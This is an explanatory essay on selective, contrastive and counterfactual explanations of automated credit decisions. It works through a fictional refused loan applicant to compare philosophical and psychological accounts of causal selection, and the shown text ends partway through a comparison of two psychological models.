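# Selective and contrastive explanations of automated decisions, and the case for complete causal accounts

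## A refused loan and what it would mean to explain it

An automated decision is one that a computer system makes about a person, usually by turning information about them into a score and comparing it with a threshold. Lenders use such systems to grant or refuse credit, and employers use them to sort job applications. The decision subject, the person the decision is about, may want to know why it went the way it did. Sometimes the law supports this request. In the United States, for example, a lender that refuses credit must give the applicant specific reasons. The explainer is whoever answers, usually the organisation that built or uses the system.

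Ordinary answers to "why?" leave out nearly all of an event's causes. In *Causal Explanation* (1986), the philosopher David Lewis gave the example of a car crash in which the road was icy, a tyre was bald, the driver was drunk, the corner was blind and another car was coming. Had any one of these been absent, the crash would not have happened, or would have been much less likely. Each also had its own chain of causes, going back to the building of the road and the birth of the driver's grandmother. Nobody recites all this, and Lewis concluded that why-questions "inevitably get partial answers". For *Explanation in Artificial Intelligence* (2017), the computer scientist Tim Miller surveyed over 250 publications, mostly in philosophy and psychology, and likewise concluded that people rarely if ever expect to hear the complete cause of an event. He cites a psychologist's diagram of a story,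 a few paragraphs long, about a fatal accident. The diagram has over 20 events and 30 causes, of which people mention a handful.

If explanations between people are always partial, it would be odd to require a lender to explain an automated decision completely. But unlike a witness to a crash, a lender has the decision system in its possession and could, in principle, print out everything the system did with an applicant's data. It also has a stake in which reasons the applicant hears. Miller observes that an explainer can want to win trust while the listener wants to understand, and that an explainer who wants trust may do better with a convincing explanation than with one that is more likely to be true. When a lender gives two or three true reasons, an outsider can't tell whether it is selecting them as any good explainer would or drawing attention away from the reason the applicant could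 complain about.

### Ana's application

Ana and her lender are fictional. The lender's scoring model adds up points for five factors, which are the items of information it uses (machine-learning researchers call them "features"). The lender approves every applicant who reaches 100 points. Ana scores 85, and the lender refuses her the loan.

| Factor | Ana's points | Maximum | Average, applicants at or just above the pass mark | Average, all applicants |
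|---|---|---|---|---|
| Income | 20 | 40 | 28 | 24 |
| Length of employment | 10 | 24 | 14 | 20 |
| Card utilisation | 15 | 30 | 25 | 21 |
| Recent applications | 18 | 20 | 17 | 15 |
| Age of credit file | 22 | 25 | 18 | 16 |
| **Total** | **85** | **139** | **102** | **96** |

Card utilisation is the share of her credit limit that Ana is using, and a lower share earns more points. Recent applications are her other recent requests for credit, and fewer is better. The age of her credit file is how long credit agencies have held records on her.

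The two columns of averages follow guidance from the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), the US agency that writes the rules on consumer credit. Its *Comment for 1002.9* describes two ways for a lender to pick out the factors that counted most against an applicant. The lender can compare her points with the average among people who only just passed or with the average among everybody who applied. The choice changes which of Ana's factors comes out worst. In the employment row, the people who just passed have fewer points than applicants in general, but they make up for it on the other four factors.

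Two months before Ana applied, the same lender cut the limit on a credit card she already held. The cut raised the share of her limit in use, which lowered her utilisation points from 30 to 15. Without the cut, she would have scored exactly 100, and the lender would have approved the loan.

Card companies sometimes cut the limits of customers who have been paying on time. According to the CFPB's *New report explores the impact of credit card line decreases on consumers*, about 67 per cent of people whose limits fell showed no sign of a recent missed card payment. The median cut removed roughly three quarters of the available credit. Afterwards, the median borrower in every band below the best credit scores was using 94 per cent of what remained. Credit scores tended to fall around the same time, though for people with no recent missed payment the median drop was only 1 to 12 points, on a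 scale where 720 counts as excellent. Ana's loss of 15 points out of a possible 139 is steeper, so the example exaggerates the usual effect to let one event tip the decision. Few accounts lose part of their limit in any one quarter. The Federal Reserve Bank of Philadelphia's *Large Bank Consumer Credit Card Balances* puts the share at 1.48 per cent for the last quarter of 2025, including cuts that cardholders requested. The highest share since the series began in 2012 is 2.46 per cent, in the third quarter of 2020.

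The CFPB also noted that credit reports did not show whether a cut reflected the borrower's risk or a change in the lender's policy. Another lender looking at Ana's file would have seen high utilisation but not the reason for it. Her own lender made the cut and has the reason on record.

### True answers to Ana's question

Suppose Ana writes to ask why the lender refused her. It could send back any of these replies, and every one would be true.

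- Her score was 85 and the pass mark is 100.
- Her income earned 20 points out of a possible 40.
- Her length of employment earned 10 points, half the average for all applicants.
- Her card utilisation earned 10 points fewer than the average for people who just passed.
- The lender cut her card limit two months earlier, which cost her 15 points.
- With 15 more points for income, she would have had the loan.
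- The lender set its pass mark at 100, and a pass mark of 85 would have let her through.
- The lender's table allows up to 40 points for income, where Ana is weak, and only 25 for the age of a credit file, where she is strong.
- She earned 20, 10, 15, 18 and 22 points on the five factors, and the sum fell short.

The sixth reply is a counterfactual explanation, meaning that it states a change in the factors that would have produced a different decision. Utilisation would also support one, because full marks for it would have brought Ana to 100. Length of employment counted against her, but full marks for it would have left her at 99, so changing it alone could not have reversed the decision.

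A lender that sends one or two of these replies and keeps back the rest is practising causal selection, which means mentioning only a few of the many causes without which the event would not have happened. The causes it leaves out often include background conditions, which are factors that the outcome needed but that people do not call its cause. *The Metaphysics of Causation*, in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, takes the stock example of a house fire from the legal theorists H. L. A. Hart and Tony Honoré. The fire needed oxygen as much as it needed the short circuit, but almost everyone names the short circuit as the cause. In Ana's case, the pass mark is an obvious candidate for a background condition. Her refusal depended on it just as it depended on her utilisation, yet few lenders would list it as a reason. People could well disagree about whether the limit cut is also a background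 condition.

John Stuart Mill thought that the distinction had no scientific basis. In *Of The Law Of Universal Causation*, a chapter of his *System of Logic* (1843), a man eats a certain dish and dies. People say the dish killed him, although his constitution, his state of health that day and perhaps even the weather also had to be as they were. Mill held that the real cause is all of these together, and that strictly speaking nobody has the right to call one of them alone the cause. But he accepted that people may leave some conditions unsaid. When a man slips on a ladder and dies, it is harmless to omit his weight because listeners will assume it, and other conditions may be irrelevant to the purpose at hand. This gives a rough test for what the lender can leave out. Ana presumably knows that there is a pass mark, but she may have no idea that the limit cut lowered her score.

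Her question is also ambiguous, because the refusal could be compared with different alternatives. Miller, following the philosopher Peter Lipton, calls what happened the fact and the alternative the questioner has in mind the foil. Here the fact is the refusal. The foil might be an approval, the approval a colleague on the same salary received last week, or the approval Ana herself would have received three months ago. A contrastive explanation answers "why this rather than that?" by citing what made the difference, so changing the foil can change the answer. Lipton, in *Making a Difference*, illustrates this with a famine in India. A farmer blames the drought, and an official of the World Health Organization blames the government for failing to store food. Both can be right, because the farmer is asking why the famine came this year and not in other years, while the official is asking why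 it struck India and not some other country.

*Explaining Explanations in AI* (2018) points out that the foils for an automated decision are limited by the model and the features available to it. Foils in everyday explanations don't have this limit. Ana's lender can use its table to compare her with any applicant, real or imagined, but only on the five factors it contains.

### What a complete account would contain

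A complete causal account covers every factor that contributed to an outcome and how those factors combined. Ana's would fit on a sheet or two of paper. It would include her points on the five factors, the rules that turned her records into those points, the instruction to add the points up, and the pass mark.

The limit cut would not be on that paper, because the model received Ana's utilisation but no information about why it was so high. Lewis used the phrase "whole explanation" for something far larger, the whole truth about an event's causal history. For Ana, that would include the limit cut, the lender's motives for making it, the meeting where somebody chose 100 as the pass mark, and the earlier causes of each. He thought it very unlikely that anyone could ever know or convey so much. The usual definition, applied to a decision system, covers only what the model used and what it did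 with it. That standard is achievable, but an account can meet it in full and still omit the event that changed the outcome.

An explanation can, however, reasonably stop before it covers every cause. Lipton argued in *Contrastive Explanation* (1990) that a cause can explain an effect even if the cause is itself unexplained, since otherwise every explanation would need another and no one would ever understand anything. High utilisation explains something about Ana's refusal, whether or not she learns why it was high.

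Most of the dispute concerns systems much more complicated than Ana's points table, and their decisions are usually harder to explain completely. A neural network turns inputs into outputs through many layers of arithmetic, using weights, which are numbers learned in training. Large networks have billions of weights, and a complete account of one refusal might have to include them all. *Contrastive Explanations for Model Interpretability* (2021) describes the decisions of such models as complex and noisy statistical processes that are difficult to explain completely, and recommends contrastive explanations partly because they let the explainer leave out many factors. Even a list of the inputs can be too long to use. Solon Barocas, Andrew Selbst and Manish Raghavan note in *The Hidden Assumptions Behind Counterfactual Explanations and Principal Reasons* (2019) that learned models often use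 a very large set of features, and that advice on changing every one of them would overwhelm the recipient.

### Where the positions part

An explanation can be entirely true and still be bad. Lewis listed several ways this can happen. The explainer may say too little, cover parts of the history that don't interest the listener, give more information than the listener can handle, or fail to correct a false belief the listener already holds. People who disagree about automated decisions largely disagree about which of these failures is the most dangerous.

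Defenders of contrastive explanation want the explainer to work out which alternative outcome, or foil, the questioner has in mind and cite what made the difference. Those who favour the complete causal account want every factor stated, along with how the factors combined, so that nobody has to trust the explainer's choice. United States credit law has a fixed rule that the lender must send the applicant an adverse action notice, which states the refusal and gives a few specific principal reasons for it, such as income or length of employment. Supporters of audience-tailored explanation would give Ana, a reviewer at the bank and a government regulator different accounts of the same refusal, because each will use the account for a different purpose. Critics of selection reply that an explainer can create a false belief by stating some truths and omitting others, which psychologists call paltering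 when it is deliberate.

Barocas and his co-authors offer a practical version of the critics' worry. They argue that the power to decide what to disclose leads at best to well-meant paternalism and at worst to self-dealing. Ana's lender, for example, has a clear motive to write only "card utilisation".

One of the four questions that divide these positions is whether the line between causes and background conditions is a value judgement. If it is, a lender that treats its own limit cut as background has taken a side on who is responsible for the refusal, even if it says it is only reporting the facts.

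An explainer can also choose among true explanations. Adding up five factors was enough to produce the nine replies above, and a model with hundreds of features may allow far more, unless the law or the applicant's question narrows the choice.

Some would rather avoid the choice of reasons altogether. Publishing source code and model weights would let outsiders examine the system for themselves, but whether this serves accountability better than giving reasons is an open question. Companies have commercial grounds to resist, and Barocas and colleagues expect them to reject even modest methods of explanation if these end up revealing the model.

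It is still unclear whether selected explanations help the people who receive them. The CFPB commentary assumes that short lists do. It sets no fixed number of reasons but says that more than four are unlikely to help the applicant. It cites no evidence for that figure, and only studies of what applicants understand and do after reading such a list could show whether four is the right limit.

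## The case for answering "why this rather than that?"

How many reasons Ana needs depends on what she was asking. Supporters of contrastive explanation hold that a why-question nearly always includes a "rather than", stated or implied, and that nobody can judge an answer without knowing what the alternative is. Tim Miller's *Contrastive Explanation* (which shares its title with Lipton's 1990 paper) retells a story that the philosopher Alan Garfinkel used. A journalist reportedly asked Willie Sutton why he robbed banks, and Sutton replied that banks were where the money was. This is a good answer if the question was why he robbed banks rather than anything else, but it doesn't explain why he was a robber at all.

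### From why-questions to the Difference Condition

In *Pragmatics of Explanation*, the philosopher Bas van Fraassen (1980) defined an explanation as an answer to a why-question, so he concluded that a theory of explanation must be a theory of why-questions. On his account, a why-question has a topic (the thing to be explained), a contrast class (the topic and its alternatives), and a relevance relation, which determines what kind of fact can count as an answer. The person asking assumes that the topic is true and the other members of the contrast class are false. Ana's topic is her refusal, and her contrast class might contain only refusal and approval.

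A common objection is that van Fraassen puts no adequate limit on the relevance relation. If anything could count as relevant, a lender could answer Ana with almost any truth. Lewis set a limit by holding that to explain an event is to give some information about its causal history. This limit is still loose, because an explainer can name one cause, trace a chain of them, describe a general pattern, or say that something was not a cause. The lender's model doesn't use Ana's address, so telling her that her address played no part would count as an explanation in Lewis's sense.

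So much could be said in answer to a "why" question that people need a way to indicate what they want to hear, and Lewis thought "rather than" was one. He took someone who asks "why this rather than that?" to want a cause of what happened that would not have been a cause of the alternative, had the alternative happened. For example, he visited Melbourne in 1979, rather than Oxford, Uppsala or Wellington, because Monash University invited him. His liking for good friends, cool weather and trains was also a cause, but it would equally have been a cause if he had visited any of the other places.

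Some contrasts therefore have no explanation. Lewis held that people can describe the causal history of a chance process, but that nothing in this history explains why one outcome occurred rather than another. If a lender had one loan left and drew lots between two applicants who both had 100 points, it could explain how each of them got into the draw, but not why one won rather than the other.

Lipton thought Lewis's test was too permissive. Suppose Oxford had invited Lewis as well. The Monash invitation would still pass the test, because it helped to bring him to Monash and could not have brought him to Oxford, but it would no longer explain the choice. Similarly, Ana's 20 points for income helped to cause her loan refusal and could not have helped to cause anyone else's. By Lewis's test, they would explain why the lender refused her and not some other applicant, even one with the same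 income.

In the 1990 paper, Lipton proposed the Difference Condition. To explain why P happened rather than Q, an explainer has to cite a cause of P that has no counterpart in the events leading up to Q's failure to happen. Lipton compared two things that really happened, P and the failure of Q, whereas Lewis had compared P with an imagined Q. Under Lipton's condition, the Monash invitation explains the trip only if no invitation came from Oxford. Lipton noted the likeness to Mill's method of difference, in which an investigator compares a case where the effect occurs with a similar case where it does not, and looks for the one difference between them.

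A contrastive answer can need less than a full explanation of P because it can leave out every cause the two cases share. Neither the explainer nor the questioner has to know what those causes are. Asking why Smith caught a disease when Jones did not holds fixed every respect in which the two men were alike, including those nobody has noticed. Lipton called the result "sufficiency on the cheap". A contrastive explanation only has to identify what made the difference, given everything else, whereas a deductive one has to list enough laws and conditions to guarantee the outcome, which is hard to do for any real event.

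He also argued that the longer explanation can be less useful. In his example, his car is blowing black smoke, and some powerful being gives him a complete deduction of the smoke from laws and conditions. Many of those conditions are also causes of the engine's normal running, so if he removed one at random he might just stop the engine. He wants to know why the car is smoking rather than running normally.

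### Ben and Cara

Ben and Cara applied to Ana's lender in the same week. Ben matches her on every factor except card utilisation, and Cara matches her on every factor except income.

| Factor | Ana | Ben | Cara |
|---|---|---|---|
| Income | 20 | 20 | 35 |
| Length of employment | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| Card utilisation | 15 | 30 | 15 |
| Recent applications | 18 | 18 | 18 |
| Age of credit file | 22 | 22 | 22 |
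| **Total** | **85** | **100** | **100** |
| Decision | Refused | Approved | Approved |

The lender refused Ana rather than Ben because of her utilisation, and Ana rather than Cara because of her income. Both explanations are true, but neither would be a good explanation for the other comparison. Ana's low income can't explain why she was refused and Ben wasn't, since he has the same income. Her length of employment explains neither difference, even though she earned fewer than half the available points for it.

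These comparisons are unusually simple. Lipton admitted that real cases seldom differ in only one respect, and he left open what an explainer should cite when there are several differences, some with opposing effects. Ana's lender would face this problem. Compared with the average for applicants who only just passed, she scores 8 points lower on income, 4 lower on employment and 10 lower on utilisation, but 1 point higher on recent applications and 4 higher on the age of her file. Under the Difference Condition, all three shortfalls are candidates for the explanation, but the condition doesn't rank them, so the lender needs another basis for doing so.

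### Miller's argument and his definition

Miller thinks that explanations of AI systems should be contrastive because people's own explanations are, which he considers perhaps the most important finding of his survey. He argues that people tend to ask why when something surprises them. The foil is what they had expected, so the explainer can use it to work out what they don't understand. He also argues that a contrastive explanation can leave out what the user doesn't need. Suppose a program labels a picture as a crow, and a user asks why it didn't label it as a magpie. Highlighting the beak, feathers and feet wastes the user's time, because a magpie has those too. The user needs to hear about the magpie's white colouring. Miller links this to the philosopher Paul Grice's maxims of conversation, by which a speaker should say only what is relevant, and as much as the listener needs but no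 more.

The early expert system MYCIN let users ask why it had not done something else. But Miller complains that most later programs that answer "why not?" questions do not explicitly cite the difference between fact and foil. He also knew of no work on comparisons between two real cases, although some intensive-care clinicians had asked to see past patients who looked similar but turned out to have a different diagnosis.

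To make the idea precise, Miller builds on a definition of causation by the computer scientists Joseph Halpern and Judea Pearl. They describe a system as a structural model, which is a set of variables and equations that fix the value of each variable from the others. Some values come from outside the model. Ana's lender can be written in this form, with five variables for the factors and a sixth for the decision, which is "approve" if the five add up to 100 or more. A set of values is an actual cause of an outcome if it meets these requirements:

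- The values and the outcome both occurred.
- Some other setting of the same variables would have prevented the outcome, with other variables held at their actual values where necessary.
- The set contains nothing superfluous.

By this definition, Ana's income and her utilisation are each an actual cause of her refusal, since a better value for either would have been enough on its own. Her length of employment is not, because even the maximum score for it would have left her short. But maximum scores for both employment and recent applications would have brought her total to 101, so together they form an actual cause. Employment and the age of her file form another, since maximum scores for both would have brought it to 102. Miller calls any part of an actual cause a partial cause. All five factors are therefore partial causes of the refusal, and somebody who asks a plain "why?" has no grounds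 for dismissing any of them.

The contrast with Ben removes four of the five. Miller defines a contrastive cause, for two real cases that went through the same model, as a pair of settings of the same variables, one from each case, that meets four conditions.

1. Ana's setting is a partial cause of her refusal. Her 15 points for utilisation qualify.
2. Ben's setting is a partial cause of his approval. His 30 points qualify, because he has exactly 100 in total and the loss of a single point would have sunk him.
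3. The two settings have no value in common. This is Lipton's Difference Condition, and it rules out the other four factors, on which Ana and Ben are identical.
4. Nobody could add another variable without breaking one of the first three conditions.

The answer is utilisation, with 15 for Ana and 30 for Ben. Against Cara it is income, with 20 for Ana and 35 for Cara. Miller proves that swapping the values in such answers, taken together, also swaps the outcomes. If Ana had Ben's utilisation, the lender would approve her, and if Ben had hers, it would refuse him. Anyone with access to the model can run this check, which would expose a lender that gave income as the reason Ana failed where Ben passed.

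When the foil is imaginary, the explainer has no second case to take values from. Miller then asks whether the model allows other values that would have produced the foil, and compares Ana's actual values with those. His example is a program that identifies an image as a bee when the user expected a fly. The answer mentions that a bee has a stinger and four wings while a fly has no stinger and two wings, but it leaves out the legs because both have six. If the model can't produce the foil at all, he thinks the explainer should say so. This would apply if an applicant asked why a yes-or-no model did not offer her half the loan.

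### Finding the smallest change

Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell (2017), in *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box*, developed a way to answer a question with an imaginary foil for models far more complicated than Ana's. They wanted explanations to help people understand a decision, contest it, and see what would have to change for a better result. They argued that none of this requires explaining the model's internal logic. In their example, an applicant who earned £30,000 did not get a loan and learns that an income of £45,000 would have been enough. In their definition, every variable the explanation does not mention keeps its actual value.

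Many changes would do, so they look for the smallest:

$$\arg\min_{x'}\;\max_{\lambda}\;\lambda\,\bigl(f_w(x')-y'\bigr)^2 + d(x_i,x')$$

Here $x_i$ is the applicant's actual data, $x'$ is an altered version of it, and $f$ is the model, whose weights $w$ stay fixed. The applicant wanted the output $y'$, and the squared bracket measures how far the model's output for $x'$ is from it. The function $d$ measures how far $x'$ is from the real data, and $\lambda$ sets how heavily missing $y'$ counts against a candidate. In practice, a program finds the best $x'$, raises $\lambda$, and solves again until the output is close enough to $y'$. The final $x'$ is the data closest to the applicant's own that would have led to the other decision.

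For Ana, $x_i$ is the list 20, 10, 15, 18, 22, the function $f$ adds up the list, and $y'$ is 100. Raising either income or utilisation alone by 15 points reaches the target. No other factor can reach it alone, even at its maximum. Employment would bring the total to 99, the age of her file to 88 and recent applications to 87.

Which of the two successful changes is nearer depends entirely on $d$. The version that Wachter and her co-authors recommend as a first choice is

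$$d(x_i,x')=\sum_{k}\frac{|x_{i,k}-x'_k|}{\mathrm{MAD}_k}$$

where $k$ runs over the factors. $\mathrm{MAD}_k$ is the median absolute deviation, which measures how much people typically vary on factor $k$: take each person's distance from the median, then take the median of those distances. A change therefore counts as small if people often differ by that much. If the lender's applicants vary most on income, the nearest successful Ana has more income and is otherwise the same. If they vary most on utilisation, she has better utilisation instead. If they vary most on employment, the program would push employment up to 24 and take the last point from another factor.

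Adding up plain distances also tends to leave most factors unchanged, which keeps the explanation short. Squared distances favour many small changes. For Ana, they would spread the 15 points over the whole table, with roughly 4 more for income, 3 for employment, 3 for utilisation, 2 for recent applications and 3 for the age of her file. That counterfactual is correct, but few people would find it helpful.

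The choice of distance strongly affected the results when Wachter and colleagues tried the method on a small neural network, with 941 weights, that predicted law students' first-year grades from their earlier grades, entrance-exam score and race. They asked what would have given each student an average prediction. With plain squared distance, and race restricted to the two values in the data, the program proposed changing one student's earlier grade average from 2.7 to 8.4 and another's from 3.7 to minus 1.6. With the recommended distance, it left grades alone and changed the exam score, to 34.0 for one student. It also changed the race of both Black students in the sample to white, which showed that the network had learned to depend on race. The researchers warn that race may still have affected a decision even if a counterfactual leaves it unchanged, because each counterfactual describes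 only some of the things on which the decision depended.

### Is "rather than" only "and not"?

Some philosophers doubt that contrastive questions are a distinct kind of question. Dennis Temple argued in 1988 that "why P rather than Q?" is just an ordinary why-question about the statement "P and not Q". David-Hillel Ruben similarly treated a contrastive explanation as a conjunction that draws on the histories of both events. If they are right, the lender would have to explain both Ana's refusal and Ben's approval.

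Lipton replied that this requires far more than anyone who says "rather than" wants. To explain the conjunction, the lender would have to give the causes of both outcomes, going through ten values for Ana and Ben, even though one difference answers the question. Miller's bee example supports him. A user who knows only that the insect has four wings can't say what caused the program to label it a bee, but can say why the label was "bee" rather than "fly". Another way to reduce the question is to explain P and then point out that P ruled out Q. Lipton objected that the fact and the foil are often compatible. Ana's refusal didn't get Ben approved, and the lender could have approved them both.

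The sceptics have a point about the simplest case. Lipton described a contrastive explanation as an explanation of P on the assumption that either P or Q was going to happen. Miller turns this into a theorem: if exactly one of the two must happen, then the actual causes of P and the contrastive causes of "P rather than Q" involve the same variables. This condition always holds in a yes-or-no system, so when Ana asks why the lender refused her rather than approving her, the contrast doesn't narrow the answer, and both income and utilisation still qualify. The contrast narrows the answer only when she names somebody else, such as Ben, or an earlier date.

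### When the applicant names no foil

Most people who write to a lender will just ask why it turned them down. Miller thinks the foil is often clear from the context, and here the context plainly suggests approval. But the theorem shows that this foil is not enough to pick out one reason. Ana can't easily supply a better foil, since she has probably never seen another applicant's file.

Ana doesn't need a real applicant to compare herself with. Lipton argued that people who compare Smith with Jones often use Jones as a stand-in for Smith as he might have been. On that view, the lender could construct an imaginary Ben from Ana's own record. But someone has to decide which imaginary applicant to construct, and if the lender decides, it can choose one who differs from Ana in whatever respect it prefers to discuss. Critics of selection emphasize this power.

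As a partial remedy, Wachter and colleagues suggest giving several different counterfactuals instead of only the nearest one, chosen with attention to what the person can change. Ana would then hear about both income and utilisation, and could work on whichever suited her. A lender could also let her name the alternatives herself, as MYCIN let its users do. Both remedies seem workable for five factors, but with hundreds, the number of possible counterfactuals grows quickly and someone has to shorten the list again. The philosophy of contrast explains well what answers a question once the foil is known, but offers very little guidance on which foil an institution should assume.

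### A change in the input and a change in the world

"With 15 more points for income, she would have had the loan" is a true statement about the lender's model, but it assumes that her length of employment stays the same. Ana may well hear it as advice. If she earned the extra money by moving to a new job, her length of employment would reset to zero, and she would lose 10 points and end up with 90.

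Kasirzadeh and Smart (2021) raise a related objection in *The Use and Misuse of Counterfactuals in Ethical Machine Learning*. In their example, a bank denies a loan to Nora, a Latina woman who earns $40,000. The bank could tell her that she would have received the loan with an income of $60,000, or that she would have received it if she had not been Latina. The second statement requires imagining Nora with a different race and everything else unchanged. They argue that this makes sense only if race is a detachable biological attribute, a view they reject as scientifically outdated. If race is instead a social position created by history and power, it is unclear what would stay the same if her race were different.

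That argument concerns social categories and does not apply to a counterfactual about card utilisation. Their other argument applies more widely. A counterfactual is true if it holds in the possible situations most similar to the real one. They point out that similarity is vague and that people can order the possibilities differently. The distance function $d$ is one such ordering. For Ana's table, the vagueness is harmless as long as the claim is only about the model, because 100 points means approval on any ordering. It matters when the lender picks which change to call the smallest, and when Ana asks what would happen if she tried to make the change.

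*From What Ifs to Insights* (Shmueli, Martens and colleagues, 2025) explains why those two matters differ. Researchers who study cause and effect, in medicine or economics for example, choose a change in advance and estimate its effect on a real outcome, usually averaged over many people. Someone who explains a model's decision starts from the outcome they want and searches for a change in one person's data that would produce it. The search relies on correlations the model learned from its training data, which may not match the causes at work in the world. So a counterfactual explanation can recommend a change that has no effect on the real outcome. Suppose Ana borrows from her sister to pay down her card. Her utilisation improves, her score reaches 100 and the lender approves her, although she owes as much as before and may be no more likely to repay.

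Wachter and her co-authors accept that their method treats the variables as independent, and they give two reasons. First, counterfactuals can help people spot errors in their data, and independence is a sensible assumption for that purpose, since a lender can record Ana's income wrongly without also getting her employment wrong. Second, they think an accurate causal model of how people's circumstances affect one another would be very hard to build and harder to explain to a layperson. Where two factors obviously move together, such as income and career, they suggest changing both. That would catch the problem with Ana's new job, but only because someone thought to look for it.

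Miller replies by distinguishing the causes of a decision from the causes of whatever the decision is about. An animal's genes make it a spider, but its eight legs cause a leg-counting program to output "spider". Similarly, Ana's utilisation caused the lender's refusal, however well or badly it predicts whether she will repay. This is a good defence of contrastive explanation as an account of why a decision came out as it did, but a much weaker defence of it as advice.

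It also leaves out the cut to Ana's credit limit, which she would want to know about. Suppose she asks why the lender refused her now when it would have approved her three months ago. Under a five-factor model, the answer is that her points for utilisation have fallen from 30 to 15. The limit cut satisfies Lipton's condition just as well, because it is a cause of the refusal and nothing like it had happened three months earlier. It could meet Miller's definition too, but only if someone first added her credit limit to the model as a variable.

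## How people choose which causes to mention

Fixing the fact and the foil can still leave several causes to choose from, as it did with Ana's income, her card utilisation and the limit cut. People have the same problem in ordinary conversation, and usually settle on one or two causes without effort. Psychologists have studied how they do this, mostly by asking volunteers to judge simple invented cases. If people choose causes by a sensible method, a lender might be able to follow it.

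### Abnormal conditions

An older theory in psychology held that people explain an event by whatever is regularly present when such events happen and absent when they don't. Hilton and Slugoski (1986), in *Knowledge-Based Causal Attribution*, objected that people's judgements systematically depart from this pattern. They proposed that people look for an abnormal condition, meaning one that was necessary for the event and that sets the case apart from the normal one. In the house fire example, the short circuit meets both requirements, while oxygen meets only the first.

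Ana's limit cut fits this description well because such cuts are rare. Her 20 points for income are less unusual, since the average applicant gets 24.

Cheng and Novick (1991) defended a version of the statistical theory. They argued that people look for a pattern only within a focal set, which is a group of cases that the context brings to mind. If the focal set is ordinary houses, oxygen is always present and can't explain why some burn and others don't. This theory gives the same answer as the abnormal-condition account but puts more weight on the choice of comparison group. In Ana's case, that choice decides whether utilisation or length of employment stands out.

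### Explanation as conversation

Hilton went on to argue, in a paper of 1990, that explaining always involves someone who explains something to someone else. The ordinary rules of conversation should therefore govern it. Grice, whose maxims Miller draws on, had set these out in 1975 under four headings:

- Quality: say only what you believe to be true and have evidence for.
- Quantity: say as much as the listener needs and no more.
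- Relation: be relevant.
- Manner: be clear, brief and orderly.

Hilton (1991) gives the corresponding advice for causal explanations, which should be probably true, informative, relevant and clear. The maxim of quantity, which concerns informativeness, matters most in choosing between causes, since all of them are true and most are relevant. If Ana complains to a friend at the bank that her low salary always counts against her, the friend would tell her something new by citing the limit cut, but not by citing her income.

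*Attribution in conversational context* reports some experimental evidence that people explain the same event differently depending on what they believe the enquirer knows about it. People who pay close attention to how they come across to others were no more likely to adjust their explanations, and may have adjusted them less.

### A formula for the strength of a cause

On the conversational account, people prefer abnormal causes because listeners find them informative. Icard, Kominsky and Knobe (2017), in *Normality and actual causal strength*, suggested that the preference comes instead from the way people imagine alternatives to what happened, which doesn't require a listener. This matters for the case in favour of selection because a preference that comes from the speaker's own thinking, rather than from an effort to suit the listener, might not help anyone.

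Their model works as follows.

1. The person imagines the situation again, with the candidate cause either present or absent. The more normal the cause is, the more often they imagine it present. "Normal" covers both what is common and what is proper, so breaking a rule makes an action less normal.
2. If they imagined the cause absent, they leave everything else as it was and check whether the outcome still happens. If it doesn't, the cause was necessary.
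3. If they imagined the cause present, they let the other conditions vary and check whether the outcome happens anyway. This tests whether the cause was sufficient.
4. They repeat the exercise many times. The strength of the cause is the proportion of these checks that it passes.

With enough repetitions, the strength of a cause $C$ settles at

$$\kappa(C)=\bigl(1-P(C)\bigr)\,N(C)+P(C)\,S(C)$$

where $P(C)$ is how often the person imagines the cause present. $N(C)$ is 1 if the cause was necessary and 0 if it was not, and $S(C)$ is the chance that the outcome follows when the cause is present.

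In Ana's case, suppose the only things that could have been different were whether the lender cut her limit and whether her income earned 20 points or 35. With a pass mark of 100, the lender refuses her only if it cut the limit and her income earned 20. Suppose also that people imagine the cut in 1 out of 10 alternatives and the lower income in 6 out of 10. Both causes were necessary, so $N$ is 1 for each. The cut is sufficient only when her income is also low, so its $S$ is 0.6. The low income is sufficient only when the lender also cuts her limit, so its $S$ is 0.1.

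- Limit cut: 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 0.6 = 0.96
- Income: 0.4 × 1 + 0.6 × 0.1 = 0.46

People should therefore say that the cut caused the refusal. Now suppose the pass mark had been 110. Ana would have scored 115 with neither problem and 100 with just one, so either problem would have been enough for a refusal. Since both were present, neither was necessary, and $N$ falls to 0 while $S$ rises to 1. The strength of each cause is then how often people imagine it, which is 0.1 for the cut and 0.6 for the income. People should now say that her income caused the refusal, although nothing in her file has changed.

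Icard and his co-authors tested this new prediction of a reversal in two experiments with 480 online workers each. Each participant read a short story about two causes, such as two employees walking into a room with a motion detector. In some versions the outcome needed both causes, and in others either one was enough. Participants then rated from 1 to 7 how far they agreed that a particular cause had produced the outcome. The averages below come from the 426 and 370 people who answered the comprehension questions correctly.

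| What made the cause abnormal | How the causes combined | Rating when abnormal | Rating when normal |
|---|---|---|---|
| It broke a rule | Both necessary | 5.61 | 3.37 |
| It broke a rule | Either sufficient | 3.25 | 4.18 |
| It was unlikely | Both necessary | 5.58 | 4.58 |
| It was unlikely | Either sufficient | 3.89 | 4.67 |

The lower ratings for abnormal causes in the "either sufficient" rows are hard to reconcile with the idea that people simply name whatever is most surprising. Blame does not easily explain them either, since people rated the rule-breaker as less of a cause. But as Icard and colleagues acknowledge, the experiments did not test whether people imagine alternatives in the way the model describes. Other mental processes could produce the same ratings.

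### A rival formula

Quillien and Lucas (2023), in *Counterfactuals and the Logic of Causal Selection*, changed the model in two ways. They assumed that people imagine alternatives close to what really happened, keeping the actual value of each condition with probability $s$ and otherwise drawing a new value according to how likely it is. They also replaced the separate checks for necessity and sufficiency with a single measure, which in simple cases is the correlation between the cause and the outcome across the imagined alternatives.

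The value of $s$ that best fitted their data was 0.73. With this value and the same odds as before, people would imagine Ana's limit cut in about 76 per cent of alternatives and her lower income in about 89 per cent. The correlation with refusal is then 0.82 for the cut and 0.50 for the lower income. With a pass mark of 110, the correlations are 0.29 and 0.47. The two models therefore agree about Ana under either pass mark.

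The formulas give different predictions for a game in which a player draws one ball from each of four urns and needs three coloured balls to win. In two of the urns, one ball in ten is coloured, and in the other two, nine in ten are. The player draws four coloured balls, one more than needed, so no single draw is necessary for the win. The older formula favours the likely draws as causes of the win, but the 37 participants favoured the unlikely ones, rating them 6.45 on average on a nine-point scale, against 5.35 for the likely ones.

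In another game, the player drew one ball from each of three urns, which had a 5, 50 and 95 per cent chance of giving a coloured ball. Two coloured balls were enough to win. When all three balls were coloured, participants rated the draw from the 50 per cent urn highest. When the player missed on the 95 per cent urn but drew coloured balls from the other two, they rated the draw from the 5 per cent urn highest. A simple preference for rare events or for common ones can't account for both results.

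Quillien and Lucas measured how well each model's scores correlated with participants' average ratings, where 1 would be a perfect fit.

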